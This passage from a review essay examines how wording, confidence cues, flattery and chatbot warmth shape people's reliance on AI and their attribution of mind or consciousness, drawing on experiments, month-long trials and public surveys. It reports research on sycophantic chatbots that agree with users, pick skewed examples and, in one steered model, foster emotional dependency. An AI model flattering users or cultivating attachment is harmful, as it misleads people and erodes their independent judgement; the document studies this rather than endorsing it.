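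The greeting "I can assist you with that" made the agent seem 8% less humanlike, but reliance still rose by 1.7%, which is particularly hard to explain by perceived mind. The human-likeness question was a rough measure, though, because its options ranged from sounding like an automatically generated response to sounding like something a friend would say. It was more about style than about having a mind.

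Confident wording increases reliance much more than a greeting does. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that nobody relied on the answer after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% did after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% did after "I am certain it's". The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between similar phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between doubt and certainty is far too large to be due to chance.

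People also seem to judge an agent's confidence by comparing what it says with how it usually talks. In another of Zhou's experiments, players relied less on moderately confident statements from an agent that was usually very confident than on those from one that was usually unsure. "I believe it's" seems like an admission of doubt when the agent is usually confident, but like unusual confidence when it is usually unsure. Players could make this comparison without thinking the agent had beliefs, just as a driver learns how far the fuel gauge can drop before the tank is really empty.

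These games probably exaggerate how much wording matters in ordinary use, because a chatbot normally also gives its answer and some reasons. The reported percentages for different phrases measure reliance, not whether a confident agent seemed to have more of a mind.

### Admitting doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty in complete answers and also measured anthropomorphism in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on only half the questions, and could also check its sources or search the internet. In one group, half the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but".

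People agreed with the search engine 80.9% of the time when it expressed no doubt and 74.8% when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. Their accuracy was 63.9% without doubt and 72.8% with first-person doubt, and an exploratory analysis suggests it was higher because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

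Anthropomorphism scores were almost the same in all three groups, at about 3 out of 5, which gives little support to the idea that "I" made the difference by making the system seem more like a person. Impersonal doubt also affected people. Those who saw impersonal phrases agreed much less with answers that expressed doubt than with the others (70.9% against 84.7%), and agreement did not differ significantly between the two kinds of wording.

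When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people reported being less willing to use it and less confident in its answers, but their beliefs about its ability, honesty and goodwill did not change. They seem to have taken the doubt as information about particular answers more than as evidence about the system itself.

The researchers added the doubtful phrases at random, so doubt was no more common before wrong answers than before right ones. The phrases still helped, because people without the AI got 74.2% right, more than any group that used it. When a search engine is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people rely on it less will improve their accuracy. The same random doubt would lower accuracy if the system were nearly always right.

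Other ways of showing uncertainty can increase agreement with an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers that showed no uncertainty, a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a shade of red behind each uncertain word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring each step did not, but it made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere. Neither reliably improved accuracy.

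People may have assumed that words without highlighting were confirmed, or the detail may have made the system look careful. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the model produced the scores, so the amount of detail may not be the only cause. The main outcomes were agreement, confidence and checking, not perceived mind, and it is hard to see why red shading would make a system seem to have a mind.

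General warnings mostly affect what people report. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered every kind of stated trust it measured, but people who saw a warning were no less confident about deciding when to use a model. Lower trust ratings are therefore poor evidence that people feel less sure of their own judgement. The warnings may still have worked, since a person could become more careful without becoming less confident.

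In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These associations concern trust rather than perceived mind, and they do not establish that trust caused the errors. But they show why designers who want people to make good decisions should not simply try to raise or lower trust.

### Agreement and flattery

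*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more, both to perform well and to be moral. They were also 13% more likely to want to use it again for similar questions, both in a study with a hypothetical conversation and in one with a live conversation.

More flattery does not always bring more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average trust score of the four, 4.26 out of 5, while the objective version scored 3.73. These results would make sense if people dislike an assistant that withholds approval but gain little from extra praise. The ordinary assistant may already have been as agreeable as most people want.

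Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions in that experiment. Some of these changes were probably due to deference, but people also change their minds when a discussion makes them think, and becoming surer of an existing opinion is not exactly deference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Of the findings on sycophancy, this one comes closest to mind attribution, but people can feel understood without believing that the AI understands them. The other two papers' results on trust also don't show whether flattery led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI.

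*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how an AI's agreement can mislead people even if they don't like the system or see a mind in it. Under the paper's assumptions, a sycophantic AI chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples that represent the world. A user who treats them as a fair sample will become more confident in the hypothesis, even when reasoning correctly.

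For example, suppose a user thinks the numbers in a sequence must go up by two, when the real rule is only that they must go up. Without praising the user, an assistant gives examples that follow the real rule and also go up by two. If one in five sequences that follow the real rule goes up by two, each example should make the user's hypothesis five times more likely relative to the real rule. After three examples, a user who began with even odds will be more than 99% sure of the wrong rule.

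The paper compares this with giving people random sequences that follow the real rule. Some of these sequences contradict what people expect, which gives them a chance to notice their mistake. The best protection against this kind of error may be to ask for examples that would prove the idea wrong. Seeing the assistant as a mere machine could increase the risk of error if people assume that a machine has no reason to select its examples.

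### Perceived mind or perceived competence?

The clearest way to change deference is to change how certain an answer sounds. This worked in the trivia game, where people had little other information, and had a smaller effect with medical questions. Kim's experiment suggests that expressing doubt reduces deference by making people less confident in the particular answer, since ratings of anthropomorphism did not change. The experiment does not fully test that explanation, because the researchers had people rate their confidence in the answer but did not control it.

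There is much less evidence that humanlike cues increase trust or deference. Greetings had a very small effect on reliance, which seems to depend more on perceived competence than on human-likeness. A name, a photo and friendly wording did not detectably change trust in the financial adviser, and humanlike chatbots received no more money in the cross-national trust game. Iris's name and voice changed how people reacted to a crash, but nobody tested whether people would have let Iris overrule them.

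Perceived competence is therefore the best-supported explanation for deference on factual questions. Colombatto's study linked perceived intelligence to advice-taking, and Kadambi and colleagues found that varying competence directly had a large effect on stated trust. Mind attribution may still matter, because perceived competence includes perceived agency. There is little evidence, however, that attributing feelings to a system makes people accept its factual claims.

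Sycophancy and displays of uncertainty can also change what people believe or check without obviously changing how much of a mind or how much general competence they attribute to the AI. Selective examples mislead people by giving them skewed evidence, and an uncertainty score beside each step may make checking seem unnecessary.

Personal advice could be different, because someone deciding whether to leave a partner can't look up the right answer and may care more about whether the adviser understands them than about how much it knows. The link between seeing an assistant as a person and believing it has one's interests in mind would matter most for such decisions. To test this, researchers could give people the same advice from equally competent chatbots, describe only one as able to feel, and record what people decide.

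## Studies that follow chatbot users for weeks or months

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured people's impressions of a machine within about an hour of meeting it. Those impressions could fade as people get used to a chatbot, as Heyselaar thinks happened with desktop computers. They could also grow stronger, since people who become attached to something may want to believe it has feelings. Talking to one friendly chatbot for a month might also change someone's view of AI systems in general.

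Studies lasting weeks can test these possibilities, but only some of their results come from random assignment. Researchers can assign people to a warm or a cold chatbot, but they rarely control how long people chat beyond the required time. A finding about heavy users may therefore reflect the kind of person who becomes a heavy user rather than an effect of the chatbot.

### Three weeks with Replika

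The loneliness experiments did not show whether wanting company matters more than lacking it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) measured both in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

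On day 1, before learning which task they would get, participants filled in a 20-item loneliness questionnaire. They also rated how much they wanted or needed company, support and someone to talk to "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21, they rated Replika or the word games on 22 items covering experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness. The researchers averaged these items into one anthropomorphism score.

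Guingrich and Graziano predicted that lonelier people and people with a stronger wish to connect would both anthropomorphize more. Anthropomorphism correlated with the wish to connect (0.40) but not with loneliness (0.03). The chatbot group had only 78 people at the end, so the true correlation with loneliness could be as high as about 0.25. The results therefore don't rule out a very weak link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, and neither did the large replication of the gadget study.

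People attributed some mental states even to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent. If those who wanted company simply gave high ratings to everything, they should have rated the games higher too, but the correlation between wanting company and ratings of the games was only 0.07. So the wish for company seems to affect how people see something that could provide it.

However, the wish to connect was not randomly assigned, and people who have it may also differ in other ways, such as how they feel about AI. In an exploratory analysis of 29 measures from day 1, people with more positive attitudes to AI, and those who already believed AI had agency, also anthropomorphised Replika more. The wish to connect remained a predictor in both statistical models. But one model accounted for 75% of the variation in anthropomorphism and the more conservative one for 35%, which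 shows how unreliable it is to fit so many measures to data from 78 people.

The trial also provides little evidence about whether anthropomorphism changes with use. The researchers first measured it on day 7, when some of the novelty may already have worn off, and did not include it in their analysis of trends over time. Its correlation with the wish to connect was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21, so people who wanted company at the start still tended to anthropomorphize the chatbot more three weeks later.

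### Does a chatbot satisfy the wish for company?

The wish to connect was higher in the group that chatted with Replika than in the word-game group on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and on day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). It should have fallen if chatting met people's need for company. The groups did not differ on day 1 or day 21.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. Telling a chatbot about their day may remind people that they would like to tell a friend. But the difference was gone by day 21, and the researchers compared the groups on several measures at several times, so the result needs replicating. If the difference is real, it suggests a loop in which using a companion makes people want contact, and wanting contact makes them see more of a mind in the companion. The trial didn't test the whole loop, and the fact that the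 difference disappeared is evidence against the loop lasting long.

Chatting with Replika had no detectable effect on loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. The trial was only large enough to reliably detect differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so smaller benefits or harms are possible. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human reduced loneliness over time, but daily chats with a very supportive chatbot did not.

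People who anthropomorphised Replika more reported that it had a greater, mostly positive effect on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the wish to connect leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, which makes the chatbot affect their social lives. Their evidence is a mediation analysis with the same weakness as the one by Reani and colleagues, since people who enjoyed the chats may have rated both the chatbot and its benefits generously. Two other results make this explanation more likely. Anthropomorphism did not predict scores on the separate social health questionnaire, and people who anthropomorphised the word games also thought the games had affected their relationships more.

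### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The Replika trial compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show which chatbot features matter over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one broad feature, how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own, gradually told the user more about itself and showed an interest in the relationship.

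Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, rather than written instructions, to control how much the chatbot sought a relationship with users. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that can be added to them or subtracted from them. The researchers trained theirs for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one. Adding the vector makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. Adding half the vector has a weaker effect than adding all of it, so the researchers could adjust the strength of the behavior. Users also find steering harder to undo than a written instruction, which they can override with a request such as "talk to me like we're close friends."

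In the main trial, which ran in spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from fully subtracting the vector to fully adding it. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional subjects or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

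Most of the results compare the two relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", although on average people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. Those with a relationship-seeking chatbot also scored 10.3 points higher on a combined measure of feeling connected to it, feeling understood by it, and feeling that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings.

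Kirk and colleagues asked people whose chatbot could not remember anything between sessions whether it seemed to remember. Those with a relationship-seeking version gave answers 13.2 points higher. Gray and colleagues grouped memory under agency, so a warm manner can apparently raise at least one agency rating as well as ratings of feeling.

These effects may not be due to warmth alone, because the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 37% to 89% between doses somewhat stronger than those used in the trial. A chatbot may seem to understand a person because it agrees with everything they say about their boss.

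### What fades and what lasts

In the weekly questionnaires, several impressions changed at different rates. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session the gap was only four points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Boredom with the study can't be the whole explanation, since it would have lowered the ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions too.

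The feeling of being understood also fell, by an average of 1.7 points a week across all the versions and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the relationship-seeking versions were about 11 points ahead after the first week and about nine points ahead after the fourth. People's view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool did not change noticeably after the first week.

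These results therefore partly support Heyselaar's idea that social responses wear off with familiarity. People became less inclined to think that the chatbot understood them, but most of the difference between the warm and cold versions remained after 20 conversations. Those conversations totaled about three hours at most, though, and novelty might take longer to fade. People may also have felt less understood because they discovered what the model couldn't do, such as follow up usefully on a problem. If so, a better model might not show the same decline.

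Attachment, by contrast, seemed to grow. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished for the week, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as can happen with addictive drugs, but the late rise could reflect sadness about the ending rather than a month of growing attachment. The relationship-seeking versions produced a slightly steeper rise, which the ending alone doesn't explain, although this difference was only just statistically significant.

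The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose while their liking fell. They counted only the direction of each change, so the group could include someone whose feelings had barely moved. A relationship-seeking chatbot led to about one more such case in every 23 people than a relationship-avoiding one.

At the end of the study, participants learned that the chatbot's servers would be shut down, and could either finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to it. Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. They had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't, but the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones. Saying goodbye to a cold, formal chatbot looks more like the politeness that Nass and his colleagues studied than a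 belief that it would be hurt.

Attachment can also grow in people who deny feeling it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 participants scored higher on an attachment measure at the end than at the start, but 21 of them disagreed that they had become emotionally attached, mentioning the AI's unnatural style and limited emotional intelligence. They may have meant that they had come to rely on the AI without thinking of it as someone, in which case their higher scores are not evidence that they saw more of a mind in it.

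### Beliefs about whether AI is conscious

At the end of the main trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem when people interact with them. People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 11.0 points higher than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one. Talking about personal subjects added 5.4 points, and using a chatbot with a working memory added 4.5. In Yan and colleagues' study, simulated users also attributed slightly more mind to an assistant with a memory, and Kirk and colleagues' result supports the hypothesis that memory has this effect on real people.

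The researchers separately asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, and are upset by insults or pleased by thanks. The difference on these questions was 4.9 points, and most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. Many apparently distinguished how an AI seems from what it is, and the chatbot's manner affected their views of how AI seems about twice as much as their views of what it is.

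The effect on these beliefs also did not depend on people liking the chatbot. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version most and found the strongest version less appealing, but belief that AI is really conscious rose roughly linearly with how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Users may have believed what the chatbot said about itself, since the stronger versions expressed more emotion and made more claims about their own lives. The trial does not separate the effect of such claims from that of general friendliness, a problem it shares with the single-session experiments on warmth.

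The 4.9 points are the difference between the two groups' belief in AI consciousness at the end of the study. The researchers did not measure these beliefs at the start, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from relationship-seeking chatbots raising belief and how much from relationship-avoiding ones lowering it. Either would be an effect of the chatbot's style, but if the whole difference came from the relationship-avoiding chatbots, the relationship-seeking ones did not raise belief.

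Kirk and colleagues argue that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated use, because the same comparison after a single session showed a non-significant difference of only 0.9 points. But people in the main trial answered just after their last conversation, while those in the single-session trial answered about a month after their only one. The single session might have changed their beliefs for a day or two, which the later survey would have missed. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. Although the questions were about "AI assistants" in general, people who had just spent four weeks with one assistant may have answered with that one in mind.

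### People who choose to use chatbots more

Everyone in Kirk's trial was asked to talk for about the same time, so differences in use can't easily explain the results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let use vary more in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

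The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of them. Fang and colleagues reported some effects of both in a March 2025 version of the paper, but the revised abstract no longer reports them. Perceived mind was not a main outcome, so the trial can't show whether the small effect that a voice has on it in a single session lasts for a month.

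People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more and were more socially attracted to it also tended to be more dependent on it. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so neither establishes cause. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use the chatbot more.

Following people for longer can at least show which change comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that they ran four surveys, four months apart, and that between 26% and 30% of people in each said they used chatbots socially.

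People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next survey, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more use, but more use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to use is therefore more consistent than the evidence that use leads to loneliness, which depends on a single survey question.

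Even the first link may not be causal. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but a slowly worsening depression could make someone feel isolated in March and turn to a chatbot in July. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

The study is about use rather than mind attribution, and Guingrich and Graziano's results are a reason to treat the two separately. Loneliness may help explain who uses a companion app but not how much of a mind they see in it. If so, a survey of the app's users would find many lonely people and many who think their companion has feelings, even if neither the loneliness nor the belief had caused the other.

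## Surveys of the public and reports from everyday use

Experiments can show what changes people's views of a chatbot, but not how common those views are among the public. Surveys can estimate that, as long as the answers don't depend too heavily on how researchers word the question. People's own accounts of AI can't show how common a view is, but they come from everyday life and may include cues that nobody has tested in a laboratory.

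### The first estimate

The usual baseline comes from Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. In mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, they surveyed 300 Americans, chosen to roughly match the US population by age and gender. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1. The widely reported finding that most of the public thinks ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness is based on the other two-thirds, who chose any higher number.

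That finding is easy to exaggerate, because the two-thirds includes even someone who chose 5 out of 100, which is close to denying that ChatGPT is conscious at all. In a press release from the University of Waterloo, where Clara Colombatto works, she nonetheless says that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

It is also unclear what a rating between the two ends of the scale means. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the scale as a measure of confidence, so a rating of 20 means that ChatGPT probably isn't conscious. In Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, Colombatto describes it as a measure of degree, with some people attributing "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT and others as much as a human has. On her reading, a person who chose 20 believes that ChatGPT is slightly conscious. The labels at the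 ends of the scale fit either interpretation, so the two-thirds probably include some people who doubt that ChatGPT is conscious and some who believe it is, at least slightly.

The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto and Fleming had expected the opposite, because they thought regular users would come to see it as a tool. Colombatto told Imprint that they don't know which comes first. Frequent conversation could make ChatGPT seem more conscious, or people who already think it is conscious could want to talk to it more. Enthusiasm for technology could also lead to both.

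Other evidence is inconclusive. In the ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people's previous use of AI had no detectable effect on how humanlike they found a chatbot. In Kirk's month-long trial, belief in AI consciousness depended on the manner of the chatbot people had used. If manner matters that much, measuring only how often people use chatbots will miss a lot, since one person may use them daily for affectionate conversation and another for spreadsheet formulas.

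### A lower figure one year later

In the summer of 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans the same question as part of their experiment on advice. This time 43% chose 1, and the other 57% allowed some possibility of consciousness. Chance alone would produce a drop this large from the earlier result less than one time in a hundred.

Public opinion may really have shifted, perhaps because more people had tried ChatGPT and found its weaknesses. That would count slightly against the idea that using ChatGPT makes people see more consciousness in it. The advice task probably didn't cause the drop. People who did the task before rating ChatGPT gave it an average of 24, compared with 19 for those who rated it first, although the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive.

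The second study's figure may be lower simply because it removed more careless participants. Someone who picks a number from 1 to 100 at random has a 99% chance of being counted as attributing some consciousness, so careless answers raise the percentage. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who had failed too many attention checks during the advice task. If those 82 had answered at random and stayed in the sample, the 57% would have become 64%. The earlier survey had no advice task, so it could not screen people this way, though it may have used other checks.

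The median rating in 2024 was 6, so at least half of the sample rated ChatGPT 6 or lower. The mean was higher, at 21.5, because a minority gave high ratings. The published figures imply that even people who answered above 1 gave an average rating of only about 37. If the researchers had counted only ratings above 10 as attributing consciousness, instead of all ratings above 1, no more than half the sample would have qualified, and newspapers would have reported a different result.

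The same participants gave ChatGPT an average score of 59 for intelligence but 12 for experience. Their ratings of its consciousness were much more closely related to their ratings of experience than to those of intelligence. These participants seem to have understood "conscious" mainly as being able to feel, whereas Gray and colleagues' participants linked consciousness to both dimensions about equally.

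### Why another survey found 75%

Schimmelpfennig's team found that 75% of people in ten countries rated a chatbot as conscious on a five-point scale. On a comparable threshold, that is at least 34 percentage points higher than the American result, rather than the 18 points that separate 75% from 57%. The 57% includes everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, while the 75% includes only people who chose the conscious side. The Americans' mean rating was 21.5, so at most 41% of them can have chosen a number above 50, and only if almost everyone else chose 1 or 2.

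The number of options on the scale can't explain much of this. A person who would choose 6 out of 100 would naturally choose 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, and neither is on the conscious side. People also gave low answers on a five-point scale to a different question in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Participants rated how likely it is that a computer could ever become conscious, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average was 2.28, even though "ever" includes any future machine.

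Differences between countries could explain more. Only one of the ten samples was American, and people in six of the countries found the chatbot more humanlike than people in the other four, which included the US. Suppose the ten samples were the same size. If everyone in those six countries had called the chatbot conscious, the overall figure would be 75% even if only 37.5% of people in the other four had, which is compatible with the American survey. But unanimity is unlikely. If the share in the six countries was 85%, the other four would have to average 60%, which is still too high to fit the American ratings.

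The remaining difference is timing. Schimmelpfennig's participants had just spent about four minutes talking to a chatbot that replied to whatever they wrote, while many of the Americans had only read a paragraph about ChatGPT before they rated it. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which seeing as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. A recent conversation also changes what the question seems to be about, because people asked about a chatbot they have just used may report how it came across. Kirk's participants distinguished between how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they really are.

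Timing seems the most likely main cause, but nobody has varied all these factors in one study. Researchers could easily do so by giving people in several countries the same 100-point scale, half of them before a conversation with a chatbot and half afterwards, and asking separately how conscious the chatbot seems and how conscious they think it is.

ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), by Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss, cites a more recent survey in which roughly one in three chatbot users had thought that their chatbot might be conscious. This is lower than 57%, although a passing suspicion seems to require less conviction than a rating. One possible reason is that people who have never wondered about it may still choose 6 when a researcher asks, but they should answer no when asked about past thoughts.

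Another problem is that respondents take "AI" to mean different things. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that when Americans think of AI, 29% think first of chatbots, 8% of robots and science fiction, and 7% of images and videos. A survey that asks whether "AI" could be conscious will therefore collect some opinions about ChatGPT and some about film robots. Colombatto and Fleming avoided this problem by naming ChatGPT, but surveys that don't name a system are hard to compare with theirs.

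Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, point to evidence that people may form these judgements on the spot, and that the judgements may change with framing and timing. If so, many people have no settled view for a survey to measure. A change in the percentage from one year to the next would then be meaningful only if the researchers had kept the wording, question order and system the same.

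### Aware but not conscious

A study from LMU Munich shows that a single word can make a large difference to how people judge states of mind. According to idw's German-language press release *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (2026), the philosophers Louis Longin and Ophelia Deroy and their colleagues ran experiments with 1,092 people. Some participants read short scenes in which an AI responded more or less strongly to its surroundings, such as noises or other people's emotions. Others read the same scenes with a human in the AI's place. Everyone then judged the character's state of mind.

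People attributed more consciousness and awareness to more responsive characters, whether AI or human. But they rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. Their awareness ratings for AIs and humans were much closer together.

*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* appears to be an earlier version of the same work, with 719 British participants in four studies. One study asked only about awareness and another only about consciousness. In a third, participants rated both, and they now judged highly responsive machines to be less aware than equally responsive humans, as if the mention of consciousness had reminded them that they were judging a machine. The fourth study paired awareness with a question unrelated to the mind, which helps test whether any second question would have the same effect. The researchers attribute the change to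 the mention of consciousness.

Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate ChatGPT's consciousness first and 20 other mental states afterwards. If the Munich result applies there, the first question may have lowered some of the later ratings, and people might see more of a mind in the same chatbot if the order were reversed.

The study is evidence that people see AI as less conscious than humans, which hardly anyone disputes. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people see AI as conscious, which is how the press release presents it. Someone who rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 20 out of 100 and their neighbour's at 100 would fit both the Munich result and the American surveys. The least responsive human is also a tough standard for an AI to meet, because readers already know that humans are conscious, however they behave. If a man doesn't look up when a door slams, readers will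 assume that he is tired or absorbed in something.

Participants may also have taken "aware" to mean only "detects and responds". People might say that a car is aware of the wall behind it, meaning only that it has sensors and beeps. Deroy suggests that people may use mental words for AI because they have no better ones. If participants used "aware" in this sense, the similar ratings for AIs and humans show that they read the scenes accurately, not that they attributed a mind to the AI.

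Still, responsiveness also raised the consciousness ratings, which are harder to dismiss as a figure of speech. The experiment thus provides evidence for a cue that surveys about ChatGPT can't isolate. The result fits a systematic review cited by Macrine, which found that people most reliably attribute beliefs and goals to artificial agents that produce language and respond to what someone does. However, the Munich participants only read about an AI, and a reader has less reason than a user to feel that the AI is responding to them.

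### Stories people tell about machines with minds

Researchers can also find cues by asking people when a machine has seemed to have a mind. Shank and Gott (2019), in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, published 266 such accounts from Americans on MTurk. They collected them in 2018, before most people had used a language model, so the machines included voice assistants, game characters, customer-service systems and robots.

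Participants in the first of two surveys chose one of four prompts related to agency. Of the 159 accounts, 63 described a machine doing something unexpected, 46 a machine in control of resources or an outcome, 30 a machine that acted on its memory, and 20 a machine that seemed to plan or make sophisticated decisions. The second survey had four prompts related to experience, and 50 of its 107 accounts were about a machine that someone mistook for a human, 22 about humanlike physical features, 21 about a machine that expressed desires or beliefs, and 14 about one that seemed to feel pain, pleasure or distress.

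Experiments on unpredictability suggest that surprise has some effect, but these numbers don't establish that it is the most common trigger, because they partly reflect how easy each prompt was to answer. The prompt about surprise asked only for something unexpected, and nearly everyone has a story about a computer doing that, while far fewer people have seen a machine appear to suffer.

Shank and Gott also advertised the subject of the surveys when recruiting, which probably attracted people who had a story to tell. They then removed 44 of the 310 coherent answers because they didn't fit the instructions, for example because the story contained no AI. This was sensible for gathering good examples of encounters with AI, but it means the collection can't show what share of people have had such an experience, or what share of encounters with machines produce one.

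The accounts also cannot show that a cue led people to see a mind. Shank and Gott asked only for encounters in which the machine did something mindlike, so they have no ordinary encounters to compare with these. Even if 80% of the accounts mentioned a surprise, we would need to know how often surprises occur when nobody sees a mind. If 80% of all memorable dealings with computers involve a surprise, then surprise makes no difference to whether people see one.

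After describing their encounter, participants rated the machine from 1 to 5 on 16 statements about its mind. "Has a mind of its own" averaged 2.26 in the first survey and 2.53 in the second, while the capacity for emotional pain or pleasure averaged only 1.48 and 1.92. Only the ability to plan, remember or act to meet goals scored above 3 in both surveys. So people can readily tell a story about a machine that "seemed to" remember or want something without believing that it has much of a mind.

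The collection offers realistic accounts, which Shank and Gott suggest researchers adapt for experiments. An experimenter could take a story about a voice assistant that remembers something, write a second version in which it forgets, and test whether readers attribute less of a mind to the assistant that forgets.

### Companion forums

Forum posts are useful because people write them unprompted. In Mubashir and colleagues' study of three Reddit communities about AI companions, posts that expressed positive emotion, especially joy, were more likely to treat the chatbot as humanlike, and emotionally neutral posts were less likely to. Both patterns were stronger in adults than in teenagers.

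Joy could lead people to see more of a mind in a companion chatbot, or seeing more of a mind in it could make them happy. But part of the correlation may come from the topic of the post. Someone asking why the app crashed after an update will probably write in a neutral tone and call the chatbot "the app", while someone describing an anniversary with their companion will probably sound happy and use its name. The same user could write both posts without changing their view of the chatbot, and such posts would still produce the correlation.

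Users who find their companion dull have little reason to post about it, and those embarrassed by their attachment may keep quiet. A count of humanlike descriptions on these forums would therefore not be a reliable estimate of how common they are among companion app users in general.

### ELIZA, LaMDA and Claude

The most famous reports of minds in machines come from a few people. The reports are useful mainly because these people spent longer with a system than most experiments allow, and two of them explained publicly what had impressed them.

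The earliest case, ELIZA, is the least well documented in this respect. Users shared intimate thoughts with the program, and Weizenbaum called their emotional bonds with it "powerful delusional thinking", according to ScienceAlert. ELIZA asked users about their experiences and beliefs, so the obvious cue is its apparent interest in them. That cue is inferred from how the program worked and what its users did, because Weizenbaum's remark doesn't show how the users themselves explained their bonds. They may also have answered its questions out of habit, as Nass and Moon's account would suggest.

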